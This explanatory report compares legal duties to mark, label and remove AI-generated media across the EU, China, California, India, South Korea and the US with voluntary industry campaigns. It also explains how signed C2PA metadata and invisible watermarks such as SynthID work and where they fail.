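# Generated media: compulsory labels and platform duties compared with voluntary industry campaigns

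## Generated media and the ways to manage it

Generated media is any image, video, sound recording or text that artificial intelligence (AI) has made or substantially altered. A user can describe a picture or clip to a tool such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini and have the tool make it, or upload a photograph and ask for changes. Much of the output is harmless, such as jokes, adverts, illustrations and office prose, but some of it deceives the people who see it, and some harms the people it depicts. Governments have begun to pass laws that require AI companies to mark what their tools produce, platforms to label or remove it, and people who post it to disclose that AI was used. Companies have responded with promises, shared technical standards and campaigns that teach the public what to look for. How well either approach can work depends on the problem it is meant to address.

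### What counts as generated

Survey participants in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI credits in social media feeds, read a definition that covers both fully and partially generated content. Fully generated content is an image, video, text or sound that AI creates entirely, often from written instructions. Partially generated content is existing material in which AI has added, replaced, removed or reconstructed parts.

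Platforms define AI-generated content differently. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of 40 platforms. TikTok's definition covers any image, video or audio that machine learning has generated or modified, while many platforms have no explicit definition. The drawback of a broad definition is that it can cover routine edits, because editing software now uses AI for them. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) gives automated subtitles, noise reduction and colour correction as examples of AI use that may not trigger any duty to disclose under European law.

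The word "deepfake" covers much less than "generated media". It refers only to pictures, sound and video that AI has made or changed and that people could mistake for a genuine record of someone or something real. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by hand and judged 177 to be generated or altered. Only 75 of those were deepfakes. Many of the others were infographics, illustrations or scenes that no viewer would mistake for a recording. A rule confined to deepfakes would not cover any of these others, including some that the researchers thought could still do harm, such as stylised depictions of politicians.

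### How it differs from older fakes

People faked pictures long before AI, and the most common method is still to post a genuine photograph with a false caption, which needs no special software. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, sorted about 150,000 posts on X that users had called misleading through Community Notes, the platform's system of crowd-written corrections. Genuine material in a false context made up 60% of the image posts and 76% of the video posts. AI-generated material made up 16% and 13%, and most of the remainder was conventionally edited. The AI share is held down by posts from as far back as 2021, and it has climbed steadily, often jumping after the release of a new image or video tool. Even so, a perfect system of AI labels would have left most of the misleading images and videos in this collection unlabelled.

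AI changes the cost, volume and realism of media. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) adds up the counts that video generators disclose and estimates that the world will make between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, about 3.8 billion of them with one tool, Grok Imagine. Many of these videos will never appear in a public feed. Including training and idle machines, each uses about 100 watt-hours of electricity, which costs a penny or two at household prices. Detecting deceptive content and tracing its source remain slow, costly and technically demanding by comparison, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026).

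The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, cites an experiment in which people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. GPT-4o is now more than two years old. In a study of cloned voices, listeners mistook the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time.

### How common it is

No one has a complete count of generated media, and the published figures differ mainly because they count different things. For text, *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's detection software flagged as AI 18% of the posts its users scanned on five platforms between July and October 2026. The rates were 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X, and about 5% each on Reddit and YouTube. Pangram, a rival firm that also gathers data through a browser extension, found that up to 41% of the long posts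 its users saw on LinkedIn were probably AI-generated, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Both companies sell detection, and people who install a detector are not a random sample of readers, but the similar LinkedIn figures are still some evidence that AI-generated posts are common there.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, among them #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and the share on Instagram was far lower. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, reported a much higher figure in *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. It opened one new TikTok account in May 2026 and classed 59% of the first 500 videos as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI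 content made to farm views. The same exercise on YouTube Shorts gave 21%. One account per platform is weak evidence because feeds adapt to their users, and "slop" is partly a matter of taste. Kapwing's larger sample, 10,742 videos sorted by topic, better shows where slop is concentrated. It made up 57% of the videos in the children's category and 1.3% of those in fashion.

Deepfakes are less common. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and 43 of the 400 posts they annotated (11%) were deepfakes. They counted only posts with clear signs of AI generation, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

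### Four problems in one word

Complaints about the "spread" of generated media run together four problems, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The volume of generated media can be a problem even when nobody is fooled. Of 100 videos that Kapwing checked under the tag #cartoonkids, three were human-made. Labels do not help toddlers, but acting against the accounts that produce such media reduces its volume. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in automated AI posting had produced over 80% of the AI imagery in their TikTok results, so measures against fairly few accounts could remove a lot of it. YouTube has taken similar action, closing 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and nearly five billion views, as Constantin reported in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (2026).

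Reach, the number of people who see an item, is very uneven. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few posts drew most of the views. Their sample leans towards popular posts because they drew on what platforms were recommending. On X, Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of misleading image posts with the most engagement as among misleading image posts in general. For video, the ratio was 1.25. A platform could therefore label nine in ten deepfakes and still miss most of the views if the tenth spread widely. Demotion, which means recommending a post less, reduces reach directly.

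Labels and education campaigns address only part of the problem of deception, because fraud often bypasses social media. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminals who clone a relative's or an executive's voice and ask for a money transfer. A phone call has no feed where a label could appear, so the person who answers can rely only on what they already know. This is an argument for teaching people about voice cloning, whatever the law requires on labels.

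Harm to the people depicted does not depend on anyone being fooled. Sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and girls. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. An "AI-generated" notice on such an image may keep viewers from being deceived, but it does not stop the image from circulating. The same report notes that child sexual abuse material is harmful even when everyone can see that it is synthetic. The useful remedies for these harms are to take the image down or to stop the tool from making it.

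### The options, from least to most compulsory

| Option | Who has to act | What it asks | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education campaign | Viewers; companies, charities or governments pay | Learn to recognise generated media and to check before believing or sharing | Deception |
| Voluntary pledge | AI developers and platforms that choose to join | Keep a public promise, for example to mark files or label posts | Deception, mostly |
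| Co-regulation | Companies under a legal duty | Meet the duty; a code that they may choose to sign fills in the details | Deception |
| Compulsory marking and labelling | AI developers, platforms, people who post | Mark files so that software can recognise them; show labels; disclose AI use | Deception |
| Removal duty | Platforms | Take specified content down, usually within a set time after notice | Harm to people depicted |

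Real programmes often combine several of the five approaches. TikTok labels videos and has also announced a $2 million fund for experts to produce material on AI literacy. *Deepfake Defences*, a paper by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes AI developers signing up to watermarking schemes while the law makes it an offence to share deepfake intimate images. Ofcom's own powers cover only some types of deepfake. Co-regulation is the least familiar of the five approaches, and the main example is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to make their output recognisable to software, and a separate code of practice sets out how. The March 2026 draft that Sekwenz examined called for two marks in each file: signed information attached to it and an invisible watermark within the content.

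None of the five options acts directly on volume. Where platforms limit it, they do so through their own commercial rules, such as limits on which videos can earn money. Ranking the options by how compulsory they are also does not match what platforms report doing. Sekwenz examined the database in which platforms record their moderation decisions for the European Commission and found, under "synthetic media", about 130 million removals, 19 million demotions and only 1.4 million labels up to April 2026. The database does not show that a platform removed something *because* it was synthetic, and platforms may apply many labels that they never record there. Still, platforms plainly remove and demote content in this category routinely, even though public debate tends to concentrate on labels.

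### The two paths to a viewer

A labelling rule works only if five steps succeed in order. An AI tool puts a mark in the file, someone posts the file with the mark intact, the platform's software reads the mark, a label appears where people can see it, and a viewer notices the label and responds to it. Each step depends on the one before, so losses multiply. If every step succeeded four times in five, about a third of viewers would benefit (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33).

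Rijsbosch and colleagues tested the middle of this chain. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of the files. They then posted the files to four platforms without tampering with them. Under these favourable conditions, 61% of the uploads carried a label after 24 hours. When they downloaded their posts, the platforms had removed most of the original marks, so anyone who saved and reposted a clip would start the chain with a file less likely to carry a mark. People who intend to deceive can also remove the marks themselves or choose a tool that never adds them. Marks are therefore most likely to be missing from the files that matter most, and for those files the simple multiplication above, if anything, overstates how often labels appear.

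If generated media carries no mark, the person posting it can still declare the use of AI, usually by ticking a box at upload. The platform can also run a classifier, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Declaration depends on the poster's honesty, and classifiers sometimes label genuine footage as AI-made.

The last link is also complicated, because "respond" can mean several things. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) separates three purposes of a label. A label meant only to tell people that AI played a part can be short, provided they notice it. A label meant to improve their judgement of a news item needs to explain how the publisher used AI. A label meant to give people control over what they see achieves little without a filter or an opt-out. If lawmakers want the second or third result but require only the first kind of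 label, they won't get it, however well the technology works.

An education campaign involves fewer steps. People see it, learn something, and later remember and apply it while scrolling or on the phone. This requires no mark on the media and no cooperation from the toolmaker or the platform. A campaign can also cover what labels miss, including cloned voices on a call and genuine photographs with false captions. It can also be aimed at people who might make or share sexual deepfakes, in which case it protects other people rather than its audience.

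Campaigns that teach people to spot generated media rely on viewers to check every item, and checking is getting harder. Rijsbosch and colleagues have long experience with AI content, yet in five of the 500 posts they could not find clear signs of AI even after close study, although the platform had labelled all five as AI. Odd hands and garbled lettering are flaws of particular tools, so advice to look for them may not stay useful as the tools change. Advice to ask where a clip came from, and who else is reporting it, should last longer, but it takes more effort than most people will spend on a fifteen-second video.

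## What the laws require

Three parties handle a generated file before a viewer sees it: the company that makes the AI tool, the person who posts the file and the platform that shows it. China puts duties on all three. India does too, although it regulates the person who posts mainly through the platform. The European Union (EU) puts duties on toolmakers and people who post professionally, and lets platforms choose which measures to take. California's rules apply to toolmakers now and to large platforms from 2027. South Korea's rules apply to companies that offer AI products. US federal law has no general labelling duty, but it requires platforms to remove sexual images when the people in them report them.

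The EU has the most detailed rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act. The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system for anything other than a personal, non-professional purpose. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that makes a clip with it is a deployer. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, ranks the relevant documents by legal force. The Act is binding. The European Commission's guidelines interpret it but are not binding, and a code of practice offers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

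### The toolmaker

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The technique must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider can therefore argue that a mark is good enough even if a determined user could remove it.

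The marking duty applies whether or not the material might fool anyone, so a cartoon dragon needs a mark as much as a fake news clip does. Tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged are exempt. The European Commission also excludes source code, very short outputs and material that only machines will read. A film studio need not mark intermediate footage, but the finished output needs a mark.

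The duty still applies to a system released free under an open-source licence. It does not apply to a bare model, because Article 50 covers systems, meaning working products, and not the components from which people build them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage developers of such components to build in marking but do not require it. Someone who downloads an image model and runs it at home may therefore produce files that no company had a duty to mark.

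Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union had amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. The new Article 111(4) delayed only the marking duty in Article 50(2), giving providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers of tools launched after 2 August had to mark output from the first day, and deployers had to label deepfakes visibly from 2 August, however old the tool was. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, describes the extension as a transition for older AI systems in general. A deployer who relied on that wording could have started labelling four months late. The transition is now over, so providers must mark the output of both old and new tools. Files generated before 2 August do not need to be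 marked retroactively.

China's rules are older and require more. Four government agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and these took effect on 1 September 2025 with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. A toolmaker must add a visible or audible label, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that records the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a number identifying the item. The standard specifies details that European law leaves open. Lettering on an image must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, and the label on a video must stay up for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. If a user asks for a file without the visible label, the toolmaker can supply it after making clear that the duty to label now falls on the user, and must keep a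 log for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio clip, giving the company's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a visible label, which users can always decline, and a free tool for checking whether their system made a given file. The Act does not cover text. AB 853, an amending law of October 2025, moved the start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Companies that break the rules face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

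India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The amendments cover realistic audio and visual material that people are likely to take for a real person or event, and exclude routine editing done in good faith. A service that lets people make such material must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata. The government's October 2025 draft would have required the label to fill at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules set no minimum size.

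South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 31, a company that offers generative AI must tell users beforehand that they are dealing with AI, and must label the output. If the output is hard to distinguish from reality, users must be able to clearly recognise the notice. For other output, the government accepts a machine-readable mark as long as the company tells the user at least once that AI made it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

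Labels do little for people depicted in sexual deepfakes, and the AI Omnibus added a ban on the tools that make them, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A company may not offer a system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that makes child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for the purpose, as well as general tools that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Breaches of the Act's prohibitions carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

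### The code that fills in the European duty

Article 50(2) requires marks without naming a technique, and the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content supplies the detail. Six independent experts drafted it between September 2025 and June 2026, with comments from more than 187 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 June. It has one section for providers and one for deployers. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the drafters found no single marking technique sufficient. They ask providers to combine at least two layers where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, and to give outsiders a way to check files. The section for deployers covers where to put a label and how it should look, includes an optional EU icon, and allows a spoken notice for audio.

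In this form of co-regulation, signing the code is optional but changes how the authorities check a company. The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), regulators can still investigate a signatory, because adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance. They will look mainly at whether the company does what the code asks, and they may reduce a fine if it has done so.

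A company that does not sign the code breaks no rule, but it has to show by other means that its marks and labels work. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that such companies may have to compare their own measures with the code's point by point, and may receive more requests for information. Industry also had a reason to help write a serious code, because the Act would have let the Commission impose common rules on everyone if it had found the code inadequate.

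The code had about 190 signatories at the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) counted 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the providers. The figure of 103 overstates the number of toolmakers, because sellers of marking and detection software can also sign that section. Some important toolmakers are not on the list, including the image generator Midjourney and xAI, the company behind the prolific video generator Grok Imagine, but both still have to mark their output under Article 50(2).

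Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act. It therefore does more to help companies that already intend to comply than to pressure those that do not. The code also leaves interoperable watermark detection for later. According to Reed Smith's timeline, providers have until 2 February 2027 to put it in place, two months after the last marking deadline.

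### The platform

A platform that only carries other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act, so Article 50 does not require it to read marks, keep them in the file or show a label. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, but cannot fine them under this Article for removing marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms removed most of the marks from the test files. A platform that has its own AI generator, however, is the provider of that tool and must mark what the tool makes.

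The Digital Services Act places further duties on very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks that their services create, such as risks to elections, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Article 35(1) lists measures that platforms may take. Point (k) of that list covers making deepfakes distinguishable "through prominent markings" and giving users an easy way to indicate such content themselves (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

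Point (k) is one option on a list, so the law does not require platforms to label. A platform could instead show the Commission that it demotes or removes dangerous fakes. It must do something, however, because the duty to reduce the risk is binding and carries fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Point (k) is broader than the AI Act in one respect, since it covers fakes made with any technology, including ordinary editing software. Many of the conventionally edited fakes that Chrysidis and colleagues counted on X would fall outside the AI Act but within point (k).

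China gives platforms much less discretion. Under Article 6 of the Measures, a platform must check each file's metadata for a hidden label and then place the post in one of three classes:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| The metadata contains a hidden AI label | The content is AI-generated |
| The metadata has no label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
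| Neither is present, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The platform then writes its finding and its own name or code into the file's metadata for the next platform to read. The wording of the three notices shows viewers how strong the evidence is, and it lets a platform act on a weak signal without claiming something it cannot prove. However, a software error may lead a platform to mark someone's real footage as suspect.

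California's AB 853 covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it shows that AI made or substantially altered a file, and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly remove it. They are not required to run a classifier on files without such data or to ask the person posting whether AI was used. From the same date, sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures, which closes part of the gap that the EU's rules leave for open models. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer the option of marking genuine recordings.

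In India, platforms with more than five million registered users must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic material through risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. That could cost far more than a fixed fine, because the platform could then be liable for each unlawful post. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to act on a court or government order to take down unlawful content. When someone complains of an intimate image of themselves or of being impersonated, including with altered images, the platform has two hours to act, down from 24, which leaves little time to judge whether the complaint is honest.

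The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers only intimate images published without consent, including both real photographs and realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts have had to run a reporting system for these images. After a valid request from the person depicted, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces these rules, which apply whether or not the image carries an "AI-generated" label. However, the victim has to find the image first, and a slightly altered copy may not count as identical.

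### The person who posts

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. An ordinary viewer must be able to see or hear the disclosure by the time they first see or hear the content, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Commission also rules out notices in terms of use or under layers of menus. If people are likely to join a video or broadcast partway through, one notice at the beginning is not enough. Deployers may use a platform's own labelling button.

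A private person is not a deployer under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media is outside the Act, however many people see the post. A draft of the guidelines in the spring had treated making a deepfake publicly available as taking it out of the personal sphere. The final version looks at the person's role instead. Someone who regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity, such as a creator who earns advertising income from videos, acts professionally and must label.

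That line is easy to apply to companies but hard to apply to individuals, because a viewer or regulator cannot tell from a post whether the account makes money. It also misses much political deception, which comes from people who want influence rather than income. A candidate's private supporter may not have to label a post even when the candidate's paid staff would.

A deployer must disclose a deepfake even in an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. An altered picture that plainly mocks a politician's policies qualifies for this lighter duty, but a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on social media does not, and neither does a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product. If a piece both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

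The duty is narrower for text. It covers AI-written or AI-altered text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. It does not cover novels or most advertising copy. The label is also unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to check the facts, not just the spelling. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A newspaper can therefore publish AI-written articles without telling its readers, provided that its editors check them. Readers cannot see whether the editors did, so they can infer little from a missing label about how an article was written.

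Other countries differ on whether people who post generated content must label it. China's Measures require every user who posts such content, including private individuals, to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. They also prohibit maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. California's AI Transparency Act places no duty on the person who posts, and South Korea's law does not bind people who merely use a product. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate deepfake of an identifiable person without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to have a similar offence in place by 14 June 2027.

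### What counts as a deepfake in the EU

Only deepfakes and some text need a visible label, so the number of labelled images and videos depends on how "deepfake" is defined. Under the Act, AI-made or AI-altered content is a deepfake only if it resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and people would wrongly take it for genuine or true. In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake. It reasons that a convincing invented person can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a celebrity. The plain meaning of "existing" supports a narrower reading, and a company facing a fine over an invented face would have a serious argument in court.

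Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive. The test is how it would appear to the people likely to see it, including children and others who are easier to mislead. The setting also matters. Cinema audiences do not expect the scenery to be real, so an AI-generated prairie behind a real actor needs no label, but a digitally younger actor or a replica of a dead one does. Impossible scenes, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese, are outside the definition. Minor technical edits do not turn a genuine recording into a deepfake.

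An advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is usually fine, but an AI image that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake, as does a video of an AI-generated celebrity influencer. A brand that orders an advertisement but has no say in how the agency uses AI is not the deployer, so the duty falls on the agency. Being outside the EU offers advertisers little protection, because the Commission treats posting a deepfake on the open internet as foreseeing its use in the EU. Reed Smith expects that advertisers elsewhere would have to block European visitors to be sure of avoiding the rule.

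### European fines and enforcers

A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €3 billion, and a freelance video maker with a turnover of €50,000 could face one of up to €1,500. Any person can file a complaint.

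National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. The AI Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, and of AI systems built into very large platforms. The biggest toolmakers therefore answer mainly to the AI Office, while most of the agencies, publishers and creators who must label their posts answer to national authorities in 27 countries.

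### One fake video under three sets of rules

Suppose that in December 2026 a private person uses a popular commercial tool to make a realistic video of a politician announcing a resignation that never happened. The person posts the video on a large social media platform and earns nothing from doing so.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Hidden mark, and a way to detect it | Visible label and hidden label | Hidden disclosure, offer of a visible one, free detection tool |
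| Private person who posts | Nothing under the AI Act | Declare AI use and leave the labels intact | Nothing under the AI Transparency Act |
| Platform | Reduce systemic risks, with labels as one option | Check the file and label the post | Nothing under the AI Transparency Act until 1 January 2027, then show the provenance data and keep it |

In the EU, everyone involved can obey the AI Act without any viewer seeing a label. The toolmaker marks the file, the person who posts the video has no duty, and the platform may deal with the risk in some other way. Other laws still apply, such as defamation law, data protection law and national rules on the use of a person's image, but they generally depend on the politician or an authority acting after the video has spread. If a paid campaign worker posted the same video as part of the job, the campaign would be a deployer and would have to label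 it visibly from the first viewing. A person who ran the account as a regular source of income would have the same duty. An obvious parody from either would still need a notice, though a less intrusive one.

In China, viewers should see a label twice, once in the picture and once beside the post. Anyone who crops out the visible label to deceive people breaks the Measures, as does anyone who fails to declare the use of AI. If someone uploads a screen recording, which has none of the original metadata, the platform must still label the post as suspected AI content if its software detects traces of generation. Separate Chinese rules on deepfakes, in force since January 2023, forbid people to use such tools to make or spread fake news, so a correct label would not make a fake news video lawful.

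In California, the toolmaker must embed the hidden disclosure this month, but the person can decline the visible one. From January, the platform must check for the hidden data and tell viewers what it finds, so they would see a notice even without the poster's cooperation. A screen recording would defeat this because it would not carry the hidden data, and the platform would have no duty to look further. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not help the politician either, because the video is not sexual.

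## How a generated file is marked and read

Labelling rules depend on software that can tell whether AI made a file. The software can look for signed information attached to the file, for a signal hidden in the picture, sound or words, or for a match in the toolmaker's records of its own output. If it finds none of these, a classifier can still estimate whether AI made the file. A positive result means something different with each method, and a negative result from any of them is only weak evidence that the file was made without AI.

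### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its picture or sound, such as the date and the camera model. Ordinary metadata is easy to change, so it proves little. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped found, publishes a standard that protects metadata with a digital signature. Viewers see this signed metadata under the name Content Credentials.

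The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI tool marks an image. When the tool finishes the image, its software writes a manifest, which records what made the file and any later edits. The software also computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key that belongs to the tool's maker.

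Software that later checks the file first confirms that it has a signed manifest. It then confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted ones. Finally, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the two match, nobody has altered the file since the company signed it.

The check cannot show whether the manifest was accurate when it was signed. A company's data centre is a fairly safe place to sign files because its operators have good reason to protect the key. On a personal computer, the owner controls all the software and may be able to get a false statement signed. A dishonest signer, or someone with a stolen key, could therefore give an AI image a valid manifest that describes it as a camera photograph. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is, but when Young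 and colleagues wrote in January 2026, there was no guidance on how websites should show this to users.

An accurate manifest can also mislead. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky in a genuine news photograph. The manifest correctly records an AI edit, but a website that shows only an "AI" notice makes a real event look fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original.

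The biggest practical weakness of signed metadata is that it is easily lost. Uploading, resizing, converting or screenshotting a file can remove the manifest, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. The problem is worse for text, because a Word document or PDF can hold a manifest but a paragraph pasted into a post cannot. A missing manifest is not evidence that a file is genuine or generated, because most genuine files never had one. More files may carry one as camera makers adopt the standard, and Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras already sign photographs. People may then start to distrust images and video without credentials, including footage of abuses that a witness shot on an older phone.

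### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the content, so it remains when a file loses its metadata. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had already used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID for images consists of two neural networks: an encoder that makes slight changes across the finished picture, and a decoder that looks for them. The developers train the two together to minimise the decoder's errors in telling marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after everyday changes such as cropping, compression, rotation and photo filters. The marked picture also has to look the same as the original, so training limits how much the two can visibly differ.

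A larger ε makes the mark easier to read after damage, but also easier to see. Hiding more information makes it harder to keep the mark both sturdy and invisible. To test visibility, the team showed colleagues marked and unmarked copies side by side and asked them to pick out the marked one, aiming for a success rate close to the 50% expected from guessing. Black-and-white photographs, logos and nearly uniform images are the hardest to mark because they have little detail to hide a change.

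The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. That is far too little to hold a file's full history, but enough for a reference number that leads to a manifest on a server. This is the main reason to use metadata and watermarks together, since the metadata holds the detail and the watermark can recover it if the metadata is lost. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and stored records of output. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all 20 the software had found a valid manifest, in the file or through the watermark, whose hash matched the file. If the watermark leads to a manifest but the hash does not match, the checker knows which tool the file probably came from but not what has happened to it since.

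Watermarks survive ordinary handling well. In the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the platforms stripped most marks, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find their own signals. But Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed invisible watermarks almost completely with little damage to the image or sound, and they expect skilled attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat every current method. California's law asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. On this evidence, invisible marks can meet that standard against casual users but not determined ones.

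Watermarks also need to resist forgery. If someone could copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph, a checker would report the photograph as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues reduce this risk by making each mark depend on the picture that carries it, so that a mark copied elsewhere should not work. They can update the decoder as new attacks appear, but they cannot update marks in pictures already in circulation, so any weakness in an early version of the mark remains in those pictures.

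Companies also have to decide who may use the decoder. Fact-checkers and platforms need it, but an attacker with unlimited access can keep altering a file until the decoder no longer detects the mark. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the marks are. According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), Google and Meta have published watermarking code, but it is unclear how closely it matches the code in their products.

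### The chance of a false match

A decoder reads a string of bits from any picture, marked or not, so an unmarked picture can match by luck. Suppose a watermark has n hidden bits and the software reports a match if at least k of them agree with the expected pattern. If each bit read from an unmarked picture is as random as a coin flip, the chance that the picture passes is

P = Σ C(n,i) / 2^n, summed over i from k to n,

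where C(n,i) is the number of ways in which exactly i of the n bits can match.

One of the rival systems that Gowal and colleagues tested uses a 32-bit mark. If a detector requires 28 matches, the number of strings that pass, with 28, 29, 30, 31 or 32 matches, is 35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1 = 41,449. There are about 4.29 billion possible strings, so P is about 0.00001, or one unmarked picture in 104,000. Requiring only 24 matches would find the mark in more damaged files, but one unmarked picture in 286 would pass.

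The formula assumes that bits behave like fair coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues note that real bits do not. The resulting error can be large. If a quirk of the decoder made each bit match 60% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of at least 28 matches would rise from one in 104,000 to about one in 1,400.

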